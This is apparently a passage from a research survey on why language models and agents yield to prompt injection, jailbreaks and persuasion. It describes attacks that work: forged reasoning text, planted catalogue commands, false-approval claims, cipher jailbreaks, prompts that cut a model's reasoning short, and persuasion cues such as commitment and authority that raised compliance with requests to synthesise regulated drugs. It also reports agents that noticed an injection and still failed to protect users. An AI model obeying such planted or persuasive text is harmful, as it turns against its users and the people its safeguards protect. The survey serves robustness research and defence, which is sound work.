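Another solution is to make the action the attacker wants so easy that skill hardly matters. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) warns that an agent in WASP may seem to resist only because following the planted text is too much work. Its tests therefore include attacks that need a single click on a highlighted link. If an agent has read the text and doesn't click, lack of skill is probably not the reason.

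### Ability lost under attack

A model may do something easily when its user asks and badly when an attacker has manipulated it into trying. The attack may bury the request in a long story, or require the model to work through a code first. Nikolić and colleagues call the resulting loss of ability the jailbreak tax:

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

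The researchers count only the questions that the jailbroken model answered, so refusals don't count as lost ability. In most of their tests, they made Llama 3.1 models refuse ordinary maths or biology questions, then jailbroke the models and checked their answers. Nobody could have checked answers to real harmful requests as reliably.

The jailbreak tax, meaning the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, varied widely between attacks. On the 70-billion-parameter model, one simple attack caused no loss. Another, in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt until it works, reduced accuracy on school maths by 91%, from 94% to about 8%. The tax was roughly the same on the 405-billion-parameter model as on the smaller ones. A jailbreak's success rate did not predict its tax, so an attack can overcome a model's refusal completely and still get a worthless answer.

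Newer models often lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues tried 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology and science questions. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. This doesn't necessarily contradict Nikolić and colleagues' finding about size, because the studies measured different things. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, and Zhu and colleagues calculated accuracy over all questions, including any that the model failed to decode. Haiku 4.5's loss is therefore partly a failure to understand the questions, whereas the Llama results come closer to measuring only how well a model answers questions it has understood. The extra reasoning may also account for some of Opus 4.6's advantage.

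Once a jailbreak works, whatever the reason, a stronger model gives the attacker a better answer. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable. The same caution applies to WASP, where diverted agents that failed to complete the attack did so mostly because they executed it poorly.

### Changing the form or the meaning

A researcher can also change the message instead of the task, by testing two versions of the remark about Dana's form. One makes the same point in different words. The other keeps the friendly tone and position in the email but says something irrelevant. If only the first version works, the attack depends on meaning, whereas if only the second works, the model is responding to superficial features such as tone or position.

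Ye and colleagues did both with forged reasoning. Many recent models write notes to themselves before they answer. The researchers planted text that imitated the style of these notes and argued for complying with a harmful request. The forgeries worked in 61% of attempts. When another model rewrote them to keep the argument but remove the style, success fell to 10%. Ye and colleagues then restored the style but used absurd arguments, whose reasons had no bearing on whether the request was acceptable. These worked in 60% of attempts, compared with 63% for plausible arguments.

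The quality of the argument therefore hardly mattered. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models mistook the forged text for their own thinking and acted on it without checking, a failure they call role confusion. A model has to understand the request to carry it out, but nobody has persuaded it of anything. Improving its judgment of arguments might not help, because it apparently doesn't judge this one.

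Some attacks do depend on what their words mean. Wei and colleagues found that one of their attacks on GPT-4 stopped working when they reversed its meaning.

It is difficult to change only one thing at a time. A rewritten message may also be vaguer or less insistent. Ye and colleagues' absurd arguments still concluded that the model should comply, so although the test shows that the reasons did not matter, the stated conclusion may have. And if a model has learned to recognise an attack by its usual wording, a paraphrase may work better than the original, but that would be due more to the model's training than to its understanding.

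### Reading the reasoning

If a model writes out its reasoning, a researcher can look for where the attack began to work. The model might write that bookings have moved to Dana's form (it believed the email), that the email looks suspicious (it noticed the attack), or nothing about the email (it may have missed it). In one WASP example, GPT-4o had to upvote a post. It wrote that the upvote function had moved, as the planted text falsely claimed, and followed the link. At the next step, it described the attacker's goal, changing the user's email address, as its own objective. This is good evidence of yielding, because the model gave the false claim as its reason for acting.

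A model can notice an attack and still fail to act on it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* recounts a study from *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), which examined 634 steps at which a small model, Qwen3-8B, had met a planted instruction and its internal activity showed signs of this. In 47.0% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk in its reasoning but did nothing to protect the user. Understanding that something was wrong did not change the model's behaviour in these cases, which counts against the hope that vigilance comes with understanding.

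Reasoning that doesn't mention a risk is also hard to interpret. In another 30.9% of those steps, the reasoning did not discuss the risk even though the internal signal was present. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* also mentions a case in which a tool for reading a model's internal concepts found that the model had identified some retrieved text as a prompt injection without saying so in its output. A researcher who relied on the written reasoning would have concluded that the model missed the attack.

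When there are too many transcripts for people to read, another model has to judge them, and its mistakes affect the results. WASP's scores for how often agents are diverted depend on GPT-4o distinguishing an agent that is pursuing the attacker's goal from one that is merely lost. WASP identifies completed attacks with a rule instead, which is more reliable but doesn't detect anything that happens before an attack is complete.

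### Looking inside the model

Ye and colleagues use classifiers called role probes to estimate, from a model's internal activity, whether it is treating a passage as coming from its user, a web page or its own reasoning. The probes measure how much authority the model gives the text, which seems to come between receiving the text and yielding to it.

In one experiment, the tags that are supposed to determine whose words a model is reading made almost no difference. The researchers gave gpt-oss-20b a short conversation about gardening that included some of a model's reasoning. The probes gave an 85% probability that this reasoning was the model's own thoughts when the tags were correct, 83% when all the tags were removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in tags marking it as the user's words.

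The same was true of text from real users. Across four models, text that sounded like a user's still registered as 76–88% user when tags marked it as coming from a tool such as a web browser. The forgeries registered more strongly as the model's own reasoning (79%) than its genuine reasoning did (68%), and removing their style lowered this to 29%. Across 626 forgery attempts, the success rate was 9% for those that caused the least confusion and 90% for those that caused the most.

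Ye and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model might resist an attack. It may perceive that the command comes from a web page, or it may recognise a familiar kind of attack. Both produce a refusal, so an attack test can't show which one occurred, but only correct perception of the source protects against an unfamiliar attack. Ye and colleagues conclude that today's models mostly rely on recognising familiar attacks. But the probes covered only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so this explanation is less certain for the largest commercial systems.

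A probe can also measure something other than what its name suggests. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* cites studies in which a probe had learned which dataset a text came from, or in which the text's length or position could explain the result. The paper compared five internal signals on two models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, with 2,000 attacks on each and 1,000 harmless texts. It scored each signal by the probability that it ranks a random attack above a random harmless text, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It calculated separate scores for successful and failed attacks.

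On Qwen, a probe trained to detect whether an attack was present scored 0.90 for failed attacks but only 0.64 for successful ones. A measure of how far the model's attention had shifted away from the user's instruction scored higher for successful attacks (0.95) than for failed ones (0.69). An adapted version of the role probes also scored higher for successful attacks, though only slightly on Gemma (0.80 against 0.76). However, this version measured whether text registered as system instructions, not as the user's.

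A tool that reads out attack-related concepts scored 0.79 on Gemma for failed attacks but 0.52, barely better than guessing, for successful ones. The gap may mean that Gemma resists the attacks it recognises, or that the tool partly detected the refusal itself, since it also used activity from when the model was already writing its answer. To show that recognition causes resistance, researchers would have to change the recognition and see whether the resistance also changed.

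### From results to a diagnosis

Used together, the tests can narrow down what happened:

| Outcome | Results of the tests | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's aim met | Just as common in the matched control | Accident, so a simple failure |
| Attacker's aim met | Rare in the control; a paraphrase works; the same form with another meaning does not | Exploit of understanding |
| Attacker's aim met | Rare in the control; a paraphrase fails; the same style with a bad argument works | Role confusion or another response to form |
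| Attacker's aim met | Rare in the control, but the model never took in the relevant element | Oversight, so a simple failure |
| Aim not met | Model can't explain the message, or never read it | Failed reception |
| Aim not met | Model read and understood the message, can do the action, and continues the user's task | Resistance |
| Aim not met | Model starts the attacker's action and also fails when openly ordered to do it | Yielding with failed execution |
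| Aim not met | Model starts the attacker's action but succeeds when openly ordered to do it | Ability lost under attack, or a return to the user's task |

Four invented cases show how this works.

A publisher hides a line in a catalogue entry telling AI systems to recommend its rose book first. The library's assistant does so in 45 of 50 conversations, compared with 3 of 50 without the line. Paraphrases of the command work equally well, and an unrelated sentence in the same place has no effect. The attack therefore depends on the command's meaning, which makes it an exploit of understanding, but of a very basic kind. The assistant's weakness is that it follows a plain order that almost any current model can recognise, so a successor with better comprehension would be no easier to attack this way.

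A library member falsely tells the assistant that the head librarian approved her fourth renewal yesterday. The assistant grants the renewal in 30 of 50 conversations, and in none when she leaves out the claim. It grants the renewal just as often when she rewords the claim, but not when she also says that the head librarian was on holiday yesterday. The assistant cites the approval in its reasoning. This is fully an exploit of understanding, because the assistant has to understand what approval is, who can give it and which rule it overrides, and a model that understood none of this would have refused.

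An agent buys a train ticket and doesn't untick a pre-ticked box that adds insurance. The box is a dark pattern, an interface design that steers users towards choices they would not otherwise make. In the matched control, the box starts empty and the agent buys no insurance. This shows that the design made a difference, but not whether the label persuaded the agent. The agent's reasoning never mentions the box, and when the researcher replaces the label with nonsense, the agent leaves the box ticked just as often. When asked, the agent explains correctly what the original box does. It could understand the label but apparently paid no attention to it, so this is a simple failure, and a more careful agent would probably do better.

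**The agent accepts the attack but fails to carry it out.** An agent reads the email about the painters, writes that everybody now books through Dana's form, opens the form and types the date in the wrong field, so no booking goes through. A test that checks only the final result would count this as a successful defence. But the agent makes the same mistake in 8 of 10 attempts when its user openly tells it to use the form. The email did manipulate the agent, and the attack failed because the agent is bad at filling in forms. A successor that is better at forms but just as easily fooled by emails would complete the attack.

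### What a rising curve can and can't show

An attack that succeeds more often on larger models does not necessarily exploit their better understanding. Suppose it succeeds 5% of the time on a small model, 20% on a medium one and 45% on a large one. In the three-factor formula, better understanding could produce these rates if yielding stayed at 0.5 and execution at 0.9 while reception rose from 0.11 to 0.44 to 1. But the rates would be the same if yielding stayed at 0.5 and reception at 0.9 while execution rose from 0.11 to 0.44 to 1. In that case, all three models would understand the attack equally well, and the larger ones would be better at using websites. Success rates would also rise with model size if the developers had trained the larger models to follow instructions more eagerly, which would increase yielding.

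The WASP results fit all these readings. The o1 model was diverted most often and finished the most attacks, but its software and training also differed from GPT-4o's. Evtimov and colleagues attribute its higher rate of finished attacks to better reasoning about web pages and better choices of what to click, which are mostly execution skills.

Researchers can narrow the possibilities by asking each model what the attacks mean and, separately, telling it directly to do what each attack tries to make it do. They can then compare the models on only the attacks that every model understands and can carry out. If success still rises with model size, better understanding of the attacks and greater ability to carry out the actions can't easily explain it, and the larger models are probably more likely to comply with attacks they understand. If the rise disappears, the separate tests show which of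 the two abilities caused it. Scoring each model on whatever attacks it happens to understand would be unfair, because the larger models' sets would include subtler attacks.

A stronger method is to change how well a single model understands the message, for instance by explaining an obscure word in it. This keeps the model's size and training fixed. The explanation might also make the message more conspicuous, so the researcher should run a control with an equally long explanation of an irrelevant word.

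If attack success falls as models get larger, that result needs the same scrutiny. The largest model may recognize the attack, or its developers may have trained it on that exact wording. The attackers may also have tuned their text on the smallest model, in which case the text's failure on larger models shows only that the attack doesn't transfer well.

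## Experiments that vary model size and reasoning

Researchers can compare models directly by giving the same planted instruction to models of different sizes and seeing which ones follow it. Several early experiments of this kind found that larger models followed the instruction more often. Newer experiments find no consistent effect of size, but they find that extra reasoning helps a model resist a plain command, at least when the rule it should follow is clear.

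### A sentence to copy

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow, a pattern called inverse scaling. Eleven of the 99 entries won prizes, including one on prompt injection. Each of its 1,000 examples told the model to repeat or capitalise some sentences without following any instructions in them. It then showed a few solved cases, followed by a sentence containing a command, such as an order to list the Seven Dwarves. The model was supposed to repeat or capitalise that sentence too.

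The contest covered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, trained with between $10^{18}$ and $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. This number grows with both model size and the amount of training text. Models were scored by their loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct continuation. A loss of 0 means the model is certain of the right answer, and a loss of 2.3 corresponds to a probability of about 10%.

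The smallest models had a high loss because they couldn't do the copying task at all. Loss fell as training compute increased to about $10^{21}$ operations, then rose in every model family. McKenzie and colleagues think the larger models had started to follow the planted commands. The highest losses among large models came from two families that OpenAI and Anthropic had trained further with human ratings, partly to make them more helpful.

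That suggests training to obey contributed. It can't be the whole cause, because model families without this extra training also got worse. The experiment doesn't show whether the smaller models understood the commands, since nobody gave them the same commands openly. It doesn't quite show that the larger models obeyed, either, because a model that gave the correct word a low probability might have been about to list the dwarves or write something else. In the published capitalisation example, the earlier sentences all began with a lower-case letter and the last one already had its capital, so it looked different from the rest even without the command. McKenzie and colleagues add that loss can rise just because a model becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

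Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, repeated the eleven tasks on PaLM, a family of Google models with up to 540 billion parameters. The largest had about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. On six tasks, performance fell with size and then recovered. Prompt injection was not one of the six. It was among the four tasks that the researchers still classed as inverse scaling, unless they first showed the model one complete solved example:

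| PaLM model | Loss | Approximate probability of the right continuation | Loss after one solved example | Approximate probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.3 | 74% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 8 billion | 1.8 | 17% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 62 billion | 2.2 | 11% | 1.2 | 30% |
| 540 billion | 1.7 | 18% | 0.4 | 67% |

(The probabilities are $e^{-\text{loss}}$.) The largest model did slightly better than the second largest even without the example, so the classification depends on how large a recovery must be to count.

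The solved example showed the models that they should copy a command instead of carrying it out. It reduced loss most for the 540-billion-parameter model, which means that this model could do the task and had mostly been following the wrong instruction. Even with the example, the smallest model did best.

Wei, Kim and colleagues tentatively suggest that, on tasks where performance recovers, small models can do neither the real task nor a tempting alternative, which here is obeying the latest command. Medium-sized models can do the alternative, and large ones can recognise that they shouldn't. The first step doesn't fit these figures well, because the smallest PaLM model copied the sentences better than any of the others. It may not have understood the commands, or it may have understood them but been less likely to obey. The study has no test that would distinguish these two possibilities.

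### A question to translate

In *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection*, Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) tested translation, a more useful and less artificial task than copying sentences. They asked models to translate 817 factual questions between English and German, French, Romanian or Russian. For the attack, they put the same sentence before each question, telling the model to answer the question instead of translating it.

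They counted a response as a translation if it ended in a question mark. This test is crude, but the standard measure of translation quality, which compares the wording with a reference translation, was worse. In one case, a good translation scored 23 on that measure and an answer to the question scored 39, because the answer happened to share more words with the reference.

Larger models usually translated better without the attack, but with it the results differed between model families. When translating from English into German or French, GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, did best at the second or third of their four sizes and much worse at the largest, 175 billion parameters. Llama 2's chat models got worse as size increased, then better. The older T5 models showed no clear trend, and one apparent collapse turned out to be a model printing blank spaces.

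Two GPT-3.5 models reversed the decline. Sun and Miceli-Barone list them at the same size as the largest InstructGPT model, so size can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that training on computer code may have helped. It is unlikely that the newer models resisted because they understood the planted sentence less well, which is some evidence that a model can understand a command without having to obey it. However, the study did not check whether the small models understood the planted sentence.

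Sun and Miceli-Barone also found that models did worse on questions written in English, which dominates their training data, and suggest that text in a familiar language distracts them more. The normal translations allow a check on this. Averaged over the four language pairs, the accuracy figures were:

| Language of the question | Without the attack | With the attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
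| English | 73% | 52% | 21 points |
| Another language | 91% | 70% | 21 points |

The models failed to translate English questions more often than non-English ones, whether or not anyone had told them to answer, and the attack harmed translation about equally in both directions. The two rows don't cover exactly the same models, because the T5 models could translate only from English. Still, the figures give little reason to think knowing a language better made the models more vulnerable to the attack.

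### Emails, web pages and tools

Two benchmarks from the same period tested models under conditions closer to real use. BIPIA, by Yi, Xie and colleagues (2023), plants instructions in material that a model has to read for its task, such as emails and web pages. AgentDojo, by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), plants them in data that an agent retrieves with its tools. Both reported that more capable models were often easier to hijack.

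Neither result shows that better language understanding made the models easier to manipulate. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the agent completes the attacker's task, so a less capable agent may look safe because it fails at the task, which Evtimov and colleagues call "security by incompetence". The models in such comparisons also come from different developers, and the more capable ones have often had more training in following instructions, which would make them more likely to yield to an attack.

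The pattern hasn't held for plain commands on newer systems. In Ye and colleagues' tests, all but one of these systems almost always ignored such commands. Developers have had several years to train models against this kind of text, so the improvement doesn't show that size or understanding alone protects a model.

### What size adds to training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studies size and defensive training separately. The researchers tested Pythia models, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of the models did simple classification tasks, such as deciding whether an email was spam. The attacks added 10 or 25 tokens to the text, chosen either at random or by searching for the tokens most likely to cause a mistake. An attack counted as successful only if the model had classified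 the text correctly beforehand, so a model couldn't seem vulnerable just because it was bad at the task.

Size alone didn't reliably protect models from attack. On film reviews, the main search attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task that asked whether one word was longer than another, size didn't seem to matter. The only test of models that write text measured whether they refused harmful requests, and larger Qwen models resisted attacks steadily better. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the safety training those models had already received.

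They then tried adversarial training, which means attacking a model, adding the attacked texts to its training data with the right labels, and repeating. After five rounds, the success rate on several tasks had dropped from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, so they learned more from each attacked example. But each round takes more computing on a larger model, and the total computing was still higher.

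The training also generalized better in larger models. All the models had trained on attacks at the end of a text. When the attack came 90% of the way through instead, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. Size helped the training carry over to a slightly different attack but not to a very different one, which is relevant to the worry about mismatched generalization.

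Howe and colleagues also compared what attack and defence cost. For each amount of computing spent on adversarial training, $D$, they estimated how much computing, $A$, an attacker would need to succeed 2% of the time. The relationship was roughly

$$A \propto D^{s}, \qquad s < 1$$

If the defender doubles $D$, the attacker therefore needs to multiply $A$ by only $2^s$, which is less than 2. With an illustrative value of $s = 0.5$, the attacker would need 41% more computing. At every model size the researchers tested, attacks succeed more often if both sides double their computing. The balance shifted towards the defender as models grew, and the researchers suggest that defence could eventually take less computing than attack, though the trend would have to continue well beyond 12 billion parameters.

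The attacks in this study were strings of tokens with nothing in them for a model to understand or obey, so they did not work by exploiting its understanding. The study can show that large models learn a defence from fewer examples, but not whether they would learn to resist a false email equally quickly.

### More time to think

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They didn't specially train the models against the adversarial attacks, and in the text experiments they didn't warn the models about the attacks.

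In one test, the model received a factual question and a web page that contained both the answer and inserted instructions to output a particular word instead. More insertions made the attack stronger, but with enough reasoning the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings. The same happened when the model read a series of web results and the attack was in the last one.

In another group of tests, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked block of text, which the attacker could fill. The attacker wanted the model to answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer multiplied by seven. One attack filled the block with many worked examples that all gave the attacker's kind of answer. Adding examples made the attack more successful, but for any given number of examples, the success rate approached zero as the model did more reasoning.

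The attack that asked for seven times the answer failed when the model did very little reasoning, worked more often as reasoning increased, and failed again when reasoning increased further. Zaremba and colleagues think that the model with very little reasoning didn't have enough time to follow the attacker's pattern, which required it to solve the problem and then multiply the answer. In the three-factor formula, a little more reasoning would have raised execution, and much more would have lowered yielding. Testing only the low settings would have suggested that reasoning makes models easier to manipulate.

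These comparisons hold the model's training constant, including any training to obey commands. The instruction planted on the web page was simple enough that both models could probably understand it at every setting. The fall in the attack's success is therefore good evidence that extra reasoning made the models less likely to obey an instruction they understood. It is weaker evidence about hints, because reasoning might also help a model work out what the attacker wants.

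The benefit was much less clear when the rules were open to interpretation. Zaremba and colleagues had another model rewrite harmful requests until it got useful information from the target. The attacking model succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Often it had removed the harmful purpose, leaving a general question that the target's rules allowed. The researchers blame the scoring, which still compared each answer with the original harmful request. That may be a fair criticism, but an attacker who can get the same information with an innocent question doesn't need the model to break a rule.

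Human attackers also had more trouble when the model reasoned more. Forty testers tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. The researchers then tried each level's successful prompts on the other levels. These prompts worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and still worked 19% of the time at the highest, with almost no difference between the top three.

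An attacker can reduce any benefit of extra reasoning by getting a model to do less of it. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this, and it made o1-mini considerably more vulnerable than o1-preview. They point out that a developer could watch for unusually short reasoning.

They also list what a model needs before reasoning can protect it. The model has to separate the parts of its input, such as the user's request and a web page. It also needs rules about what is allowed, and it has to know them and apply them to unfamiliar cases. The experiments show that reasoning helps with applying rules to unfamiliar cases, not with the other requirements. Ye and colleagues' forgeries worked because models failed to separate the parts of their input, and more reasoning may not fix that.

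### When the reasoning is visible

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, ran similar tests on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the length of each model's reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens by cutting it off at a set limit or prompting the model to continue if it stopped early.

On Zverev and colleagues' SEP test for prompt injection, the share of planted questions that QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba, ignored in its final answer rose from about 35% to about 75% as its reasoning limit increased. The improvement probably didn't come from the model getting worse at answering questions in general, since it had more time to think. In a second test, of attempts to extract a secret from the model's instructions, QwQ-32B's resistance rose from about 60% to 80%. Reasoning made little difference to whether models refused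 harmful requests.

Wu and colleagues had explicitly told the models not to follow instructions in the text, and they think this is the main reason reasoning helped. With more time, a model could notice the rule and apply it. The experiment therefore tested how models choose between two stated commands, and doesn't show that reasoning would help where no one had stated the rule.

The benefit of longer reasoning reversed when the researchers scored the reasoning instead of the final answer. On the planted questions, R1-Qwen-14B's resistance fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000. This is partly because each extra token, like each extra attempt at an attack, is another chance for the model to reveal something it shouldn't.

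How much this matters depends on the attack. If an attacker can read the reasoning, a secret that appears there has leaked, even if the final answer leaves it out. But in prompt injection, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the attacker usually wants to change the final answer. The score still counts a model as failing if it works out the answer to the planted question while thinking but leaves it out of its reply, even though the model has done what its user asked.

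Hiding the reasoning doesn't help if the model can act before it finishes thinking. Some newer systems use tools while they reason, so an unsafe action could take effect before the model reconsiders. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could call tools while reasoning. As the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens, one Phi-4 model's resistance fell from 100% to about 87%. But the models had no built-in ability to use tools, and 100 tokens may have left little room to attempt a call. The perfect score at the lowest limit could therefore be another case of a model that was safe only because it couldn't do much. A better test would check how often the model makes a legitimate tool call at each limit.

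### Faulty information without an attacker

In a more recent experiment, *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) compared ten models from 2026. They gave agents 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, one covering professional work such as investment banking and the other covering jobs across several software applications. They then repeated each task with missing, irrelevant or incorrect information in the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the description of a tool. None of these faults came from an attacker with a goal of their own, so the experiment did not test the models under attack.

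The agents lost an average of 21.8% of their normal score on the first benchmark and 26.4% on the second. Models with higher scores on a general capability index tended to lose less, but the association was weak and not statistically significant on either benchmark. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were one point apart on the index, but Pro lost 4.4% of its score on the professional tasks and Flash lost 46.6%. With only ten models, the experiment could easily miss a moderate relationship, and the three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others on average.

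This experiment can't separate understanding a command from being trained to obey it, because most of the faults weren't commands, and an agent could fail by misreading the task as well as by trusting bad information. It does offer limited evidence on whether agents notice that something is wrong. Xu and colleagues read the full records of 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had succeeded on the normal task and failed on the altered one. The agent never remarked that anything might be wrong in 27 of them, and it didn't suspect in any of the 30 that someone had changed its instructions, context or tools. In 13 cases, its first visible mistake was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later steps. All 30 cases were failures of a single model, so they don't show how often more capable agents notice false information, or whether they would be more suspicious of a stranger's email.

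## Experiments that vary the persuasion

Experiments on persuasion use, or try to use, a plain request as a matched control for the same request with an appeal added. The library member who wants a fourth renewal, for example, can simply ask, or she can also mention the thirty children. If the assistant grants only the request with the appeal, its refusal of the plain one wasn't due to a lack of skill.

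### Are more advanced models easier to persuade?

The claim that better language understanding makes AI models easier to manipulate goes back to Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. They collected 40 persuasion techniques from psychology, communication and marketing research and sorted them into 13 strategies. The techniques include honest ones, such as citing evidence or quoting an expert, and dishonest ones, such as threats and false promises. The researchers then trained a copy of GPT-3.5 to rewrite harmful requests using whichever technique they named.

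The first test used 33,600 persuasive rewrites of 42 requests, all of which GPT-3.5 had refused in their plain form. Appeals to logic and to authority worked best, succeeding more than 60% of the time for some kinds of request, while threats worked poorly.

Next they tested five models on 50 requests. In each trial they tried the 40 techniques one after another until one worked, and they allowed up to ten trials, or 400 attempts, per request. After three trials they had succeeded on 68% of the requests with the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, 86% with GPT-3.5, 88% with GPT-4, and none with Claude 1 or Claude 2.

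Zeng and colleagues concluded that stronger models may be more vulnerable to persuasion because they understand and respond to it better, provided that their model family is open to persuasion at all. They based this on a comparison in which persuasion succeeded on 43 of 50 requests (86%) with GPT-3.5 and 44 (88%) with GPT-4. GPT-4 also had more successes after one trial, but after ten trials GPT-3.5 had 47 and GPT-4 had 46.

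The scoring may also have made GPT-4 seem easier to persuade when it was only better at answering. An answer counted as a success only if a judge gave it the top score on a five-point harmfulness scale, so a model that agreed to help but wrote something vague was counted as having refused. Rewriting the requests to be persuasive also sometimes changed what they asked for. In one published example, the persuasive version asked only for a general description.

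A test of defences gives the claim somewhat better support. When Zeng and colleagues broke the words of the persuasive prompts into unusual fragments, the success rate over ten trials fell from 92% to 24% on Llama-2 and from 94% to 62% on GPT-3.5, but only from 92% to 76% on GPT-4. They suggest that advanced models grasp the context better despite such changes. That would mean GPT-4 was better at reading the altered prompts, as it is at reading encoded requests, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 was more easily swayed by what it read. When the researchers paraphrased the prompts instead, the success rates on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were almost equal, at 60% and 58%.

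A later study of six open models shows how much the counting matters. Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, had a model rewrite 520 harmful requests in seven persuasive ways. They counted a request as successful if any of the seven versions worked, but they gave the plain version only one try. The last column below shows what seven plain tries would achieve if each were independent of the others:

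| Model | One plain try | Any of seven persuasive versions | Seven independent plain tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 19% | 72% | 78% |
| Llama 2 | 2% | 28% | 10% |
| Llama 3 | 20% | 46% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 | 2% | 30% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21% | 66% | 81% |
| Phi-4 | 1% | 29% | 5% |

That column overstates how often repeated plain requests would succeed, because a model that refuses something once will often refuse it again. Still, repeated asking might account for much of the increase for Vicuna, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1. For the other three, persuasion (or at least rewording) seems to have added something. The most effective appeal was scarcity for Vicuna and both Llamas, authority for Gemma and Phi-4, and shared identity for DeepSeek-R1.

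### Changing one social cue

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, used much closer controls. They asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a regulated anaesthetic. Each request came with one of seven principles of influence described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who was one of the researchers, or with a control of similar length and tone. They ran every combination 1,000 times, for 28,000 conversations in all. Compliance rose from 33.3% with the controls to 72.0% with persuasion:

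| Principle | Persuasive version, compared with its control | Insult: control | Insult: persuasion | Lidocaine: control | Lidocaine: persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous AI developer, not an unknown person, vouches for the request | 32% | 72% | 5% | 95% |
| Commitment | The model has already granted a milder request | 19% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Liking | The user praises the model, not humans | 28% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
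| Reciprocity | The user claims to have spent a lot of time helping the model, not a little | 12% | 23% | 85% | 92% |
| Scarcity | The model has a minute to help, not unlimited time | 13% | 85% | 48% | 77% |
| Social proof | Most other models complied, not a few | 90% | 96% | 1% | 18% |
| Unity | The user adds that the model feels like family | 2% | 47% | 30% | 54% |

The controls make it hard to attribute these differences to anything except the cue, but results also varied greatly between controls. Without any persuasion, GPT-4o mini explained how to make lidocaine in 1% of conversations when the user just asked, and in nearly all of them when the user first remarked that humans are impressive and asked for a favour. This irrelevant opening changed the model's answers about as much as the strongest persuasion did. Its refusals were evidently fragile, so a large effect of persuasion on this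 model may partly reflect how easily its answers changed.

The 1,000 repetitions don't solve this problem, because they repeat the same wording. They show that one sentence about a famous developer reliably works on GPT-4o mini, not that appeals to authority work in general. For this reason, Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles. On five further requests, persuasion raised compliance by a smaller but still substantial 28 points, from 22% to 51%. Commitment remained the most reliable principle, but the order of the others was inconsistent.

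Commitment may not be persuasion in the ordinary sense. When the real request came, the conversation already contained an example of the model complying with a similar one. A program that produces plausible continuations of text might comply again without any notion of being consistent.

The study also tested the larger GPT-4o. In about half the conversations, compliance was already so close to 0% or 100% that persuasion could hardly change it. In the rest, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 34%. That average doesn't by itself show that larger models are harder to manipulate, because it combines two very different results. GPT-4o almost never insulted the user without persuasion, but did so about 16% of the time with it. It helped with drug requests 67% of the time without persuasion, and persuasion added only 2 points. The small increase for drug requests may reflect how often GPT-4o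 already complied, rather than resistance to persuasion.

### Models that notice the tactic

The same group repeated the experiment on reasoning models in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026). In 126,000 conversations, they asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated substances. The control prompts matched the persuasive ones even more closely than in the earlier experiment. For reciprocity, the user offered the model notes in both versions, but claimed to have photographed them in one and copied them out by hand in the other.

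Persuasion raised compliance, including partial help, from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Commitment had the largest effect (47% to 83%), followed by unity (23% to 45%), while liking had one of the smallest (19% to 26%).

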